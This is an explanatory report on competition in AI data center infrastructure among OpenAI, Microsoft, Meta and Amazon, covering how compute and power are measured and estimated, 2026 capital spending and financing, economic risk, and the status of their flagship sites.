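# Competition in AI infrastructure among OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon, and what it means for national policy

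## What is AI infrastructure, and how is its size measured?

AI infrastructure is the physical equipment that companies use to build and run artificial intelligence: specialized computer chips, the buildings that hold them, and their power and cooling systems. Its basic unit is the AI data center. Epoch AI, a research group, defines one as a building or group of nearby buildings (as a rule of thumb, within about 10 kilometers) that run hardware specialized for AI and have the same hardware owner or operator. The computing capacity of that hardware is called compute. The largest sites now need more than a gigawatt of electricity, enough for a mid-sized city such as San Diego. OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon each own or use one of the five largest AI data centers.

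### What is inside

The calculations run on chips, most of which are graphics processing units (GPUs) from Nvidia, though Google has its own AI chips, called TPUs, and Amazon has Trainium. A server is a computer that combines several of these chips with ordinary processors, memory and network links, and servers are stacked in cabinets called racks. Chips working on the same model have to exchange data quickly, so builders pack them tightly. One standard Nvidia rack is a little over two meters tall, holds 72 GPUs and uses more than 100 kilowatts, about as much as 100 American homes, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*. A rack in an ordinary data center uses about 10 kilowatts.

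Fans and air conditioning cannot remove that much heat from such a small space, so a liquid coolant runs through metal plates on the chips and transfers the heat to a loop of water, which carries it out of the room. Some sites then release the heat by evaporating water in cooling towers. Others use air-cooled chillers, large refrigeration units with rows of fans, which save water but tend to need more electricity. Both kinds of equipment stand outdoors and are clearly visible from above.

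Electricity comes from the public grid through a substation, from a power plant on the site (usually burning natural gas), or from both. Diesel generators provide backup power if the main supply fails.

The chips are used for training, in which a model learns patterns from vast amounts of data, and for inference, in which the trained model answers users. Ostrovsky, in *What you need to know about AI energy use*, puts a recent large training run at around 10^26 calculations and a typical chatbot response at around 10^14, so one run takes as much arithmetic as roughly a trillion responses. Companies also use many times as much compute on experiments and unreleased models as on the final training run.

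A data center may suit inference but not training, or the reverse. In 2026 Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, leased all of Colossus 1, a data center in Memphis with over 220,000 GPUs, from Elon Musk's SpaceX. Anthropic wanted it mainly for inference, so that it could relax the usage limits on its paying customers. The site's mix of GPU types may have made it a poor place to train Musk's Grok models, according to Tom's Hardware's *Musk's Colossus 1 AI supercomputer's inefficient mixed-architecture design couldn't be used*.

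Distance from users matters little for either job. Epoch AI calculates that a signal takes about 50 milliseconds to travel from Texas to Tokyo, while a model may take ten seconds to write a long answer. Companies can therefore build data centers where electricity is available.

### Who does what at a site

News reports often call a site "OpenAI's data center" or "Oracle's data center" when both names are partly right. One example is the campus in Abilene, Texas. It is the first site of Stargate, a $500 billion building program that OpenAI runs with the cloud company Oracle and the Japanese investor SoftBank.

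Lancium found the land at Abilene and provides the power infrastructure (Robb, 2025, *Stargate Attracts More Funding for Texas-Sized AI Factory*). Crusoe is the developer, the company that puts up the buildings. It announced that it was funding them through a $15 billion joint venture with two investment firms, Blue Owl Capital and Primary Digital Infrastructure (Crusoe, 2025). Oracle is a tenant, meaning that it leases space in the buildings. It is also the chip owner, with its own Nvidia hardware inside, and the cloud provider, renting that hardware out as a service. OpenAI is the chip user, running its models there.

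Even specialist outlets blur these roles. w.media's *Crusoe tops off final AI data center in Abilene, Texas* (2025) describes the campus as leased to "Oracle and OpenAI", though the two companies have quite different roles there. The arrangement also varies by site. SoftBank is to own the hardware at two other Stargate locations, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026). In southern Ohio, OpenAI itself will be the tenant, on a 20-year lease from SB Energy, a SoftBank subsidiary, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI to lease massive new AI data centre in US* (2026).

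When an AI developer runs its models on a cloud company's chips, Epoch AI credits the compute to the cloud company. OpenAI therefore looks small in a table of owners, though it would look very large in a table of users. Nobody outside the companies can compile a full table of users with confidence, because how a site's compute is divided among users is often secret.

### The companies

Microsoft, Amazon and Google are the three largest cloud companies. Microsoft and Amazon own huge amounts of compute and rent much of it out. Microsoft is a main supplier to OpenAI, and Amazon is a main supplier to Anthropic. Microsoft and Amazon also use chips for their own models and products, and Microsoft rents extra capacity from smaller firms for its customers.

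Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, uses its chips mainly for its own work, which includes training its models and choosing the posts and advertisements its users see. That may be changing, because Meta is planning a business that would sell its spare capacity, according to The Straits Times' *Meta planning cloud business to sell AI computing power*. Meta also rents compute from Google, Oracle and the specialist firm CoreWeave.

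OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, owns very little of the infrastructure it uses and rents most of it from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, but it too wants to own more. Shapero's *OpenAI rebrands data centers as ‘compute campuses,’ unveils new framework* quotes a November 2026 statement in which OpenAI made promises about "the campuses we own and operate". The company also plans to buy Google's chips and use chips of its own design, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI plans to buy Google’s chips as part of its AI build-out* (2026).

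Three other companies matter to this competition. Google owns more AI compute than any of the four, and it is both their rival and their supplier. Oracle owns the chips behind OpenAI's largest site. SpaceXAI, which was called xAI until SpaceX bought it in February 2026, has the largest known AI data center, Colossus 2 in Memphis. *SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that SpaceX now makes more than half its money by renting compute to those two companies. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle are called hyperscalers, meaning companies that own computing facilities on the largest scale.

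### Units of compute and power

Analysts convert AI chips into H100-equivalents (H100e), a unit based on Nvidia's H100 chip, because a new chip can do several times the work of an old one and a simple count would miss the difference. They divide a chip's rated speed by the H100's, about 2 × 10^15 low-precision operations per second, and multiply by the number of chips. A million of Google's seventh-generation TPUs, for example, equal about 2.3 million H100e. Because the rated speed is a theoretical peak from a data sheet, H100e is a fair guide to the size of a site but a weak guide to how much useful work the owner gets out of it.

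Chip names can also make capacity figures ambiguous. Crusoe wrote that each Abilene building would operate up to 50,000 "GB200 NVL72s", which are racks of 72 GPUs each. Taken literally, that would mean 3.6 million GPUs per building, which would need about 5 gigawatts. Epoch AI takes such phrases to mean individual GPUs. At about 2.5 H100e each, 50,000 GPUs come to 127,000 H100e per building and 1.02 million for all eight.

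The other measure is electrical power. IT power is the capacity the computing hardware needs. Facility power adds cooling, lighting and electrical losses, and is usually 20 to 50 percent higher. The ratio of facility power to IT power at full load is called peak power usage effectiveness, or peak PUE. Unless it has better evidence for a site, Epoch AI uses a ratio of 1.2 for Google, Amazon and similar companies, and 1.4 for most other operators. Peak PUE is higher than the yearly average that companies tend to publish, because cooling uses the most power on hot days.

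Epoch AI also estimates the steps in between, using Nvidia's reference designs. Applied to Abilene, which has about 824 megawatts of IT power by the estimate in Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene*, and assuming 400,000 GPUs there, the steps look like this:

| Level | Multiplied by | Per GPU | Whole site |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPUs alone | | 1.2 kW | 470 MW |
| Servers | 1.53 | 1.8 kW | 720 MW |
| All computing hardware (IT power) | 1.14 | 2.1 kW | 824 MW |
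| Whole facility (facility power) | 1.4 | 2.9 kW | 1,154 MW |

Only about two fifths of the electricity reaches the GPUs. The last row also clears up a common confusion between IT power and facility power, which published figures for the Stargate sites mix. Crusoe gives the full eight-building campus at Abilene as 1.2 gigawatts. Multiplying 824 megawatts of IT power by 1.4 gives 1.15 gigawatts for the facility, so Crusoe's figure and the 824 megawatts describe the same buildings. The developer of another Stargate site, in Shackelford County, Texas, reports 1.4 gigawatts of IT power, which Epoch AI converts to about 2 gigawatts for the facility. Comparing that 1.4 with Abilene's 1.2 would make the sites look nearly equal, but Shackelford is planned to be about 70 percent larger.

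The two measures are not interchangeable, because chips differ in how much computing they do per watt. Amazon's site at New Carlisle, Indiana, which serves Anthropic, has more IT power than Abilene (1,037 megawatts) but only 818,000 H100e. Both measures describe capacity, and average consumption is typically 60 to 80 percent of that because hardware is sometimes idle or under maintenance.

### How outsiders estimate a site

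Companies publish few of these figures, so Epoch AI estimates most of them from public evidence. Its analysts find sites through news reports, company announcements and satellite images, in which they identify an AI data center by its combination of cooling units, rows of backup generators and a substation. Free, low-resolution images show when crews clear land and put roofs on. Paid images at 30 centimeters per pixel or finer show how many fans each cooling unit has. Diesel generators also need an air quality permit, and the application often lists their number and size.

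The fans matter because heat is a proxy for computing. From the specifications of hundreds of cooling products, Epoch AI built a statistical model that predicts a unit's cooling capacity from its type, its floor area, and the number and width of its fans. The formulas in Epoch AI's *Methodology* then run:

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

Facility power = IT power × peak PUE

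The model divides by "cooling overhead" because the cooling system also removes heat from power supplies and lights. At a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, the analysts counted seven cooling towers with two 5.5-meter fans each, and the model gave 210.5 megawatts of cooling. The water flow listed in a permit for the building converts to almost exactly the same figure. When the number and type of chips are known, Epoch AI instead multiplies the number of chips by the power each one uses, which is more reliable but seldom possible.

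Epoch AI estimates that its IT power figures fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80 percent of the time. (This factor is unrelated to the peak PUE of 1.4.) If it estimates 500 megawatts, the true value should therefore be between about 360 and 700 megawatts in four cases out of five. Where Epoch AI could compare its cooling model with other evidence, the model's estimates were between 77 and 118 percent of the reference value. But the analysts had tuned the model on some of that evidence, so the factor of 1.4 is a safer guide to the possible error.

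The model first returned 1.5 gigawatts for Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, far too much for a building of that size, because the analysts had mistaken air-cooled condensers for evaporative towers. The model cannot be used on Amazon's standard buildings, which have no obvious fans outside. The estimate for Abilene is better supported. Figures from six separate sources range from 139 to 190 megawatts of facility power per building, and Epoch AI settled on 147, or about 1.18 gigawatts for eight buildings.

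The larger gap is in coverage. Epoch AI estimates that its database covers 46 percent of the world's AI compute as of December 3, 2026, with a plausible range of 30 to 79 percent. Small sites are the hardest to find.

### Announced, under construction, operating

Data center capacity can be announced, under construction or operating, and headlines often add the three together. The data firm Sightline Climate counted nearly 6 gigawatts of capacity that came online worldwide in 2025, according to Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026). In February 2026, it found that 5 gigawatts planned for that year were under construction and up to 11 more had only been announced. Sightline expected 30 to 50 percent of the large projects due in 2026 to run late, Latitude Media (2026) reported.

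SemiAnalysis, a firm that researches the chip and data center industries, objected that this sample leans toward speculative projects from inexperienced developers, which are the most likely to be delayed, and so overstates the industry's delays. This is a good reason to distrust the delay rate, and an even better reason to exclude projects that have only been announced from any total of real capacity.

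The gap is widest in national totals. Wood Mackenzie's *US data centre developers prioritise existing project pipelines* reports that developers had disclosed plans for 331 gigawatts in the United States by early 2026, with 43 percent under active development. The 99 sites that Epoch AI tracks, most of them American, total 20.4 gigawatts of facility power.

"Operating" is also ambiguous, because sites open building by building and each company picks its own milestone. In November 2025, Crusoe celebrated the topping out of Abilene's eighth building, when the frame reached its full height. Epoch AI estimates that the building began running about a year later. Oracle confirmed in September 2026 that it had delivered six of the eight buildings, or 618 megawatts, to OpenAI. The remaining 206 megawatts in the figure of 824 are Epoch AI's estimate, based on how fast the earlier buildings went up.

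## How much are the companies spending, and where does the money come from?

Spending is easier to track than construction because publicly traded companies publish their accounts every quarter. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft together spent about $410 billion on capital expenditure (capex) in 2025, according to a Wall Street Journal tally republished by Mint (2026). They plan to spend $720 billion to $740 billion in 2026. Capex is money spent on long-lived assets, here mostly chips, servers, buildings and power equipment.

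### Capital spending in 2026

Each company tells investors how much it expects to spend over the calendar year, then revises the figure as the year goes on. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, set the forecasts side by side (Google's figures are those of its parent company, Alphabet):

| Forecast for 2026, in billions of dollars | Microsoft | Meta | Amazon | Google | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
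| Made in January | 140 or more | 115–135 | 200 | 175–185 | 640 or more |
| Made in July | 175 | 130–145 | 220 | 195–205 | 720–745 |
| Made in October | 170 | 135–145 | 220 | 195–205 | 720–740 |

The January figure for Microsoft is Fitzgerald's own estimate. In April, Microsoft's chief financial officer, Amy Hood, told investors to expect $190 billion in spending, more than the company's forecast at any date in the table, with $25 billion of that due to higher component prices. Microsoft attributed the October cut to outside suppliers delivering capacity late, and Hood said demand still exceeded supply, so the cut is weak evidence that demand is cooling.

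Meta also cited component prices when it raised its forecast in April. Memory chips in particular are scarce and have become much more expensive, so some of the growth in capex comes from higher prices rather than more equipment.

In the third quarter, Amazon spent $78.7 billion, Alphabet $51.4 billion, Microsoft $45.2 billion and Meta $34.9 billion. Together they spent over $210 billion, 84 percent more than a year earlier. Amazon's total is the least precise measure of AI spending because it includes robots and satellites (D'Innocenzio, 2026, *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results*). Its cloud division, Amazon Web Services (AWS), accounted for $51.1 billion of that total.

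On October 21, Meta (2026) narrowed its spending forecast for the year to between $135 billion and $145 billion. To reach even the low end, it has to spend $49 billion in the fourth quarter, 40 percent more than in its record third quarter. Meta raised the low end three weeks into the fourth quarter, so it presumably has large deliveries on the way.

Spending will rise again in 2027. Amazon expects to spend "meaningfully more" and Alphabet expects a significant increase. Fitzgerald thinks the four companies will likely spend $1 trillion, which would bring their 2025–2027 total to more than $2.1 trillion. As recently as April, Morgan Stanley was estimating that all tech companies would spend $2.9 trillion on data center infrastructure over the four years to 2028.

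### What capex leaves out

Companies record capex when they pay for an asset or take control of it, so capex figures omit most of what companies have only promised to pay.

Long leases are one large item that capex leaves out. Meta owns 20 percent of data center projects in Louisiana and Texas that should cost $41 billion, and it will start renting the Texas buildings in 2028 and the Louisiana ones in 2029. Other investors put up the other 80 percent, about $33 billion. Meta's capex does not include their money during construction, although Meta's rent will repay it. Capex also leaves out purchase commitments, which are contracts for chips, servers or electricity that the supplier has yet to deliver.

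At the end of October 2026, Bloomberg calculated that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle had committed about $3.2 trillion to leases and purchases, according to ITHome's *AI 基建掀起军备竞赛*. Of this, $1.3 trillion was for future lease payments and $1.9 trillion was for other purchases. Alphabet had committed over $1 trillion, nearly eight times the figure a year earlier. Meta had committed over $800 billion, nearly half of it for data center leases that had not yet begun, with payments spread over as long as 30 years. Three months before the count, Meta's commitments were almost $700 billion, according to TMTPost's *美国四大科技巨头竞逐AI，支出承诺总计超2万亿美元*.

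The $3.2 trillion is a poor guide to AI spending in any one year. Besides the long leases, it includes consumer hardware at Meta and content licenses at Alphabet and Amazon. It excludes existing debt and leases that have already begun. The companies also report their commitments in different ways. A purchase commitment becomes capex once the supplier delivers, so adding the $3.2 trillion to forecasts of future capex would count much of it twice.

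### Why OpenAI is not in the table

OpenAI has little capital spending because it rents most of its hardware. The rent is an operating cost for OpenAI and revenue for its suppliers, which include Microsoft, Oracle and Amazon. Amazon (2026) names OpenAI and Meta among the customers that signed new AWS agreements between its July and October results.

Suppose a cloud company buys $6 billion of servers that last six years and rents them all to OpenAI. The purchase counts as capex, and OpenAI must pay at least $1 billion a year for the cloud company to recover its money. Adding the six years of rent to the capex gives $12 billion or more, but only $6 billion of servers exist. If OpenAI pays about $50 billion for compute in 2026, adding that to the $720–740 billion of capex would make the same mistake on a larger scale.

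The four-company total leaves out some of the machines OpenAI uses because Oracle and CoreWeave own them. Adding those two companies' capex would correct this. OpenAI will need its own line once it owns the sites and chips it is planning.

### What a gigawatt costs

Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) puts the typical capital cost of an AI data center at $44 billion per gigawatt of server power. Of that, $30 billion is for computing hardware and $14 billion is for the building, cooling, electrical equipment, labor and land.

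Alphabet divides its spending in almost the same way. In the third quarter, about 65 percent of its investment in technical infrastructure went to servers and networking equipment and 35 percent to data centers. Alphabet expects the servers and networking equipment to last six years and the data centers between seven and 40, so it has to recover about two thirds of the money within about six years.

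The cost per gigawatt of facility power is lower, at about $30 billion, because overheads use some of that power and leave less for servers. The choice of measure greatly changes the cost estimate for Microsoft's Wisconsin site, which has a planned capacity of about 2.26 gigawatts. The middle row uses the ratio of 1.14 between IT power and server power that Epoch AI applied to Abilene.

| If the 2.26 GW is | Cost per GW | Cost of the site |
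|---|---|---|
| Server power | $44 billion | $99 billion |
| IT power | $39 billion | $87 billion |
| Facility power | $30 billion | $68 billion |

Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) uses IT power as its measure, so $87 billion is the most natural estimate of the site's cost. That is about half of Microsoft's planned spending for 2026, though the company will pay for the site over several years. In November 2025, Epoch AI forecast that the finished site would cost more than $100 billion.

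Other estimates vary even more. Bernstein, a research and brokerage firm, calculated $35 billion per gigawatt, while Nvidia gave $50 billion to $60 billion, according to *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* (2025). Bernstein thought Nvidia's estimate was probably based on later, more expensive chips. For its own estimate, Bernstein started from the price of one Nvidia rack and its share of the building, $5.9 million. At that price, $35 billion buys about 5,900 racks, or one for every 170 kilowatts. A rack alone uses less power than that, so Bernstein's gigawatt must include at least some of the overheads, and its figure should be compared with Epoch AI's $30 billion rather than the $44 billion.

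These figures date from late 2025, before the steepest rise in memory prices, so today's cost is probably higher. They also depend on tax relief. Epoch AI's cost model sets sales tax at zero because most US states exempt data center equipment.

At $30 billion per gigawatt of facility power, $720 billion would pay for 24 gigawatts, more than the 20.4 gigawatts at all 99 sites in Epoch AI's database. The companies will get less than 24 gigawatts because some of the money goes to warehouses, satellites and replacement servers, and some pays for sites that will open later.

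### Where the money comes from

Most of the money comes from the companies' existing businesses. Amazon's operations brought in $168.3 billion of cash over the twelve months to September 2026, 29 percent more than in the previous twelve. Free cash flow is the cash from operations that remains after capex. Meta's operations brought in $32.79 billion in the third quarter and its capex was $34.91 billion, so its free cash flow was minus $2.12 billion.

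A company with negative free cash flow has to use its savings, borrow or sell shares. Alphabet did the last two in the third quarter, issuing $28.7 billion of bonds and selling $12.4 billion of stock, according to Asianet Newsable's *GOOGL Stock Slumps 11% After-Hours* (2026). That was more than four times its $9.1 billion shortfall, so Alphabet was raising money well ahead of its immediate needs. Meta still had $82.45 billion in cash and securities at the end of September.

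When a company leases a data center, a developer or an investment fund pays for the building, often with loans. Lenders accept the risk because a large company has agreed to rent it for many years. The $15 billion joint venture behind the Abilene campus works this way, as do Meta's projects in Louisiana and Texas. Sometimes a hyperscaler guarantees payments without being the tenant. Alphabet has given $98.5 billion of backstops and guarantees for other companies' data centers and power equipment, according to *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3* (Rijo, 2026). Alphabet pays only if the tenants fail to, and until then the guarantees cost it little.

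Oracle is relying more on its suppliers and customers for financing. It plans to use supplier finance, in which the equipment seller waits for payment or arranges the credit, and to ask customers to pay in advance. Both reduce the money Oracle needs at the start of a project but not the project's cost, and a customer such as OpenAI that pays early has to raise the money from its own investors.

Reported profits can include gains that a company cannot yet spend. Amazon's net income for the second quarter was $62.6 billion, but that included $53.4 billion of pre-tax gains, mainly from a rise in the value of its stake in Anthropic. Amazon cannot spend that rise in value on servers until it sells some of the stake or borrows against it.

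### Signs of strain and signs of demand

Amazon's reported free cash flow over the preceding twelve months fell from $11.2 billion in December 2025 to $1.2 billion in March 2026, minus $7.6 billion in June and minus $42.4 billion in September. CNA's *Amazon sinks as AI spending eclipses fastest cloud growth in five years* (2026) quotes Dave Wagner, a portfolio manager at Aptus Capital Advisors, as saying that operations had generated plenty of cash but capital spending "just absolutely swallowed it". The four companies' combined twelve-month free cash flow fell from $209.1 billion to $62.4 billion in a year.

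| Company | Free cash flow | Cloud revenue, third quarter | Growth over a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | −$42.4 billion (12 months) | $46.0 billion | 39% |
| Alphabet | −$9.1 billion (quarter) | $30.7 billion | 103% |
| Microsoft | +$18.6 billion (quarter) | $33.2 billion | 48% |
| Meta | −$2.1 billion (quarter) | none reported | |

AI spending accounts for only part of Alphabet's shortfall. The company paid a $5.2 billion European fine in the same quarter, without which the shortfall would have been about $3.9 billion. It had also stocked up on parts for the TPU systems it now sells to customers. Alphabet's shares still fell almost 13 percent the next day, erasing $500 billion of market value (Chittum, 2026, *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*). Slower growth in Google's search business also contributed to the fall.

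Oracle is in a weaker position. It was the first large technology company whose free cash flow turned negative because of spending on AI data centers, and it does not expect positive free cash flow again until 2028. On October 28 it pledged to raise no more than $20 billion in additional financing for AI through its 2030 fiscal year, according to CNA's *Microsoft's cloud growth, cash flow offer respite from AI spending fears*. CNA also reported recent stress at CoreWeave and a record price for insurance against a default by Meta. Among the largest tech companies, insurance against default was cheapest for Microsoft.

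Demand is much less in doubt. All three cloud businesses are growing unusually fast for their size, and AWS had its fastest growth in nearly five years. Microsoft's *FY27 Q1* reports $677 billion of contracted revenue that the company has yet to earn, up 73 percent in a year. Alphabet's backlog rose from $460 billion in the spring to $567.7 billion in September.

The value of a backlog depends on the customers in it. OpenAI, which accounts for part of these orders, is unprofitable and depends on investors to pay its bills. Google is also a minority owner of one of its own customers, the joint venture Crux AI, whose contract accounts for $16.8 billion of Alphabet's backlog.

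Amazon, Alphabet and Microsoft plan about $590 billion of capex in 2026. If all three split that between equipment and buildings as Alphabet does, it will depreciate by roughly $70 billion to $95 billion a year. Their combined cloud revenue is nearly $160 billion a year higher than it was twelve months ago. That increase covers the depreciation, but the revenue also has to pay for electricity and staff, and equipment bought in 2027 will add at least as much depreciation again. Cloud revenue therefore has to keep growing at roughly its present pace.

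So far the cloud businesses have also become more profitable. AWS's operating income rose from $11.4 billion to $17.8 billion in a year, and Google Cloud's tripled to $11.1 billion. But companies start depreciating a machine only when it goes into service, so these profits do not yet reflect the full cost of the 2026 spending.

### What is at stake for the national economy

The four companies' 2026 capital spending equals more than 2 percent of US gross domestic product (GDP), but it adds less than that to GDP because much of the equipment is imported. When a company buys a $100,000 server from abroad, investment rises by $100,000, but statisticians subtract the same amount as an import, so GDP does not change.

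Some of the money pays for data centers in other countries. Construction adds to GDP only while it continues, so any lasting benefit would have to come from higher productivity.

If companies stopped building AI infrastructure, imports would fall along with investment, so the direct loss to GDP would be smaller than the drop in spending. A fall in share prices would add to the loss, because households spend less when they become poorer. This would hurt, but probably less than the recession of 2007–2009, which cost the United States about 4 percent of GDP. The boom is a systemic risk only if losses would spread through the financial system and do much more damage than the lost construction.

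The argument for that view rests on the companies' commitments, such as leases, bonds, guarantees and supplier credit, which are harder to stop than spending out of profits. A company that pays for data centers out of its profits can stop when demand disappoints, and its shareholders bear the loss, as they did when the dot-com bubble burst in 2000. The recession that followed was mild. If OpenAI could not pay Oracle, Oracle would still owe its landlords and lenders, and the landlords have lenders of their own. Several of these companies also own shares in their customers, so a customer's failure would cost them both the revenue and the investment.

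However, the largest spenders are among the most profitable companies in the world. Microsoft had $18.6 billion left over in the quarter after paying for record growth in Azure, its cloud business. Amazon's operating cash flow is growing by 29 percent a year, and Meta's cash and securities are almost 40 times its third-quarter shortfall. Customers are also using the capacity as fast as the companies can install it, which was not true of much of the fiber-optic cable that telecom companies laid in the 1990s.

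Investors could turn out to have overpaid for AI without any bank failing, so a bubble would not necessarily be a systemic risk. The systemic risk depends largely on who has lent to the developers and the smaller cloud firms, and how much those lenders could afford to lose. The hyperscalers' accounts contain little information about this. The evidence suggests that trouble is most likely to start at Oracle, CoreWeave and the projects that depend on OpenAI's rent. The quality of their debt matters more to the public than Alphabet's share price does, especially if governments agree to guarantee any of it.

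## What has each company built so far?

The four companies' flagship sites had about 3.5 gigawatts of IT power running at the end of November 2026. If the builders keep to their current plans, the same sites will reach about 8.3 gigawatts by mid-2028. The table shows Epoch AI's latest estimates for each site.

| Site | Chip owner | Chip user | Chips | First operation | IT power now | Planned IT power |
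|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stargate Abilene, Texas | Oracle | OpenAI | Nvidia B200, B300 | September 2025 | 824 MW | 824 MW (complete) |
| New Carlisle, Indiana | Amazon | Anthropic | Amazon Trainium2 | June 2025 | 1,037 MW | 1,925 MW, March 2028 |
| Fairwater Atlanta, Georgia | Microsoft | OpenAI and Microsoft (likely) | Nvidia B200 | October 2025 | 636 MW | 636 MW (complete) |
| Fairwater Wisconsin | Microsoft | OpenAI and Microsoft (likely) | Nvidia B200 | April 2026 | 369 MW | 2,263 MW, May 2028 |
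| Prometheus, Ohio | Meta | Meta | Nvidia B300 | October 2025 | 676 MW | 1,022 MW, July 2028 |
| Hyperion, Louisiana | Meta | Meta | none yet | January 2028 (expected) | 0 | 1,632 MW, January 2028 |

The B200 and B300 belong to Nvidia's Blackwell generation of GPUs. Epoch AI often has to infer the chips at a site from what the owner was buying a few months before the building opened, so the chip column is less certain than the locations and owners.

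None of the four companies owns the largest known AI data center, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2. It has 1,246 megawatts of IT power and computing capacity equivalent to 1.475 million Nvidia H100 chips. SpaceXAI, Anthropic and the coding-software company Cursor use it, according to Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*.

The lead changes often. On November 27, Epoch AI still ranked New Carlisle first and Colossus 2 second, at 946 megawatts. Three days later, Colossus 2 was ahead by more than 200 megawatts. Over the same three days, Prometheus, which had been at 471 megawatts and just behind a site in Malaysia, rose to fourth place in the world. The gaps between the top three sites are small compared with the possible error in each estimate, so their order is uncertain.

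A ranking of single sites also understates the position of Google, which owns the most compute but spreads it across many sites. Epoch AI's June 2026 data included 17 Google sites. The largest by late November, in Pryor, Oklahoma, had 637,000 H100e, less than any of the five leading sites.

### Amazon in Indiana

New Carlisle is the main site of Project Rainier, Amazon's program to supply Anthropic with Trainium chips. Crews began clearing the land in February 2024. Seven buildings were running by June 2025, 11 by December, 16 by March 2026 and 18 by October, according to Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle*.

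Outside analysts can measure little at Amazon's buildings, so Epoch AI assumes that each one starts running about five months after its roof is finished, or later if the generators look incomplete. In October 2025, the head of AWS said that about 500,000 Trainium2 chips were running in Indiana, which fits the seven buildings Epoch had counted. The latest increase in Epoch's estimate, from 910 to 1,037 megawatts, is based only on the five-month assumption.

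DataCenterNews' *AWS's $11bn Indiana data centre powers Anthropic's AI growth* (2025) reported that the campus became "fully operational" that same month, although Amazon planned 30 buildings. It dated the start of construction to September 2024, seven months after crews began clearing the land. The $11 billion in its headline almost certainly excludes the chips. Epoch AI estimates that the site has cost $39.3 billion so far, of which only about $12 billion went to construction.

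Epoch AI expects Amazon to open 14 more buildings with the newer Trainium3 chips in March 2028. The site would then have 1.925 gigawatts of IT power, or about 2.3 gigawatts of facility power, close to the 2.2 gigawatts DataCenterNews gave. The date is uncertain because Epoch AI counted 22 months forward from May 2026, when it says foundations were visible, but also describes the land as bare in an image from June 3.

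New Carlisle is only part of what Amazon has built for Anthropic. In June, Epoch AI expected two other Amazon sites, in Madison and Ridgeland, Mississippi, to reach the combined computing power of 680,000 Nvidia H100 chips by September.

### Microsoft in Georgia and Wisconsin

Microsoft's two Fairwater sites share a design. The one in Fayetteville, near Atlanta, opened first. The data center developer QTS built it, and Microsoft rents it. All four of its buildings have been running since June 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta*. Two more buildings are under construction on the campus, but Epoch AI does not know whether Microsoft will rent them.

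The one working building at the site in Mount Pleasant, Wisconsin, has 369 megawatts of IT power, as much as three and a half of the buildings at Abilene. When Microsoft (2026) announced in June that the building was complete, its president, Brad Smith, said that Wisconsin was home to "the world's most powerful supercomputer". Epoch AI estimates that the site had 446,000 H100e at the time, compared with about 1.1 million at Colossus 2 and 769,000 at Microsoft's Atlanta site. Smith may have meant a single connected machine, which would make the claim more plausible, since one building at Abilene holds only 127,000.

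Sites are also harder to compare once companies connect them. Microsoft has linked its Atlanta and Wisconsin sites through a dedicated network and uses them together to train models, according to its *From Wisconsin to Atlanta*. Together they have 1.2 million H100e, more than Abilene, but Epoch AI counts them separately because they are hundreds of miles apart.

Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin has the largest planned capacity of any site that Epoch AI tracks. In November 2025, Epoch AI's *Microsoft's Fairwater data center will use more power than Los Angeles* (2025) forecast 3.3 gigawatts across four buildings by late 2027. The current forecast in Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin* is 2.263 gigawatts across 11 buildings by May 2028. Much of the apparent drop probably comes from a difference in units, because the current figure is IT power and the older one was likely facility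 power. If so, the older forecast corresponds to 2.4 to 2.75 gigawatts of IT power, and planned capacity has fallen by 4 to 18 percent.

The delay of about half a year is more certain. In May 2026, satellite images showed that contractors had regraded the northwestern part of the site for a new layout of nine buildings. Epoch AI assumes the buildings will take two years from then to build. It had warned from the start that its Wisconsin figures were more speculative than most.

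### Meta in Ohio and Louisiana

Meta's Prometheus runs the full length of a business park in New Albany, Ohio. It combines ordinary data centers, space in buildings that QTS and Vantage developed, and large weatherproof tents. The tents go up quickly. Crews began clearing land for the northern group of tents in June 2025, and five of them had roofs by January 2026.

In August 2026 all 12 northern tents looked finished, but none was running because the gas power plant for each group of six was not ready yet.

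Epoch AI's *Meta Prometheus* puts the whole Prometheus site at 471 megawatts of IT power, counting the ordinary buildings and the southern tents in use. Infrared drone video from August 31 showed hot roof vents on four of the six southern tents (67 percent). It also suggested that turbines supplying 138.8 of the neighboring plant's 200 megawatts of capacity were running (69 percent). The two shares are close, so the observations support each other.

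The evidence for the 676 megawatts in the table is weaker. Epoch AI dated that increase to November 30 because planning documents said the power plants would be ready in the autumn. Drone footage from early September showed a full set of turbines at the northern plant, but none were running.

In July 2025, Meta said that Prometheus would be a 1-gigawatt cluster and come online in 2026, according to Economy Middle East's *Meta unveils multi-billion dollar plans for Prometheus AI data center*. If the November increase happened on schedule, the site now has between 0.8 and 0.95 gigawatts of facility power, and Meta will narrowly miss its target. If it did not, the site has closer to 0.6 gigawatts. Either way, its capacity is well below Epoch AI's June forecast of a million H100 equivalents by October, with the current estimate at 770,000.

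Meta's Hyperion data center in Holly Ridge, Louisiana, is not running yet. Crews began clearing the site, which is more than three times the size of Central Park, in December 2024. By April 2026, two buildings had roofs and much of their cooling equipment. According to Epoch AI's *Meta Hyperion*, utility equipment that can supply 1.8 gigawatts was due in service on December 1, a year before Hyperion will need it.

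Meta has said that Hyperion will reach 2 gigawatts by 2030 and eventually 5. Epoch AI forecasts that it will have 1,632 megawatts of IT power in January 2028. That amounts to 2 gigawatts or slightly more of facility power, so Meta may meet its 2030 target two years early. Epoch AI has found no concrete evidence that the other 3 gigawatts will be built at Holly Ridge.

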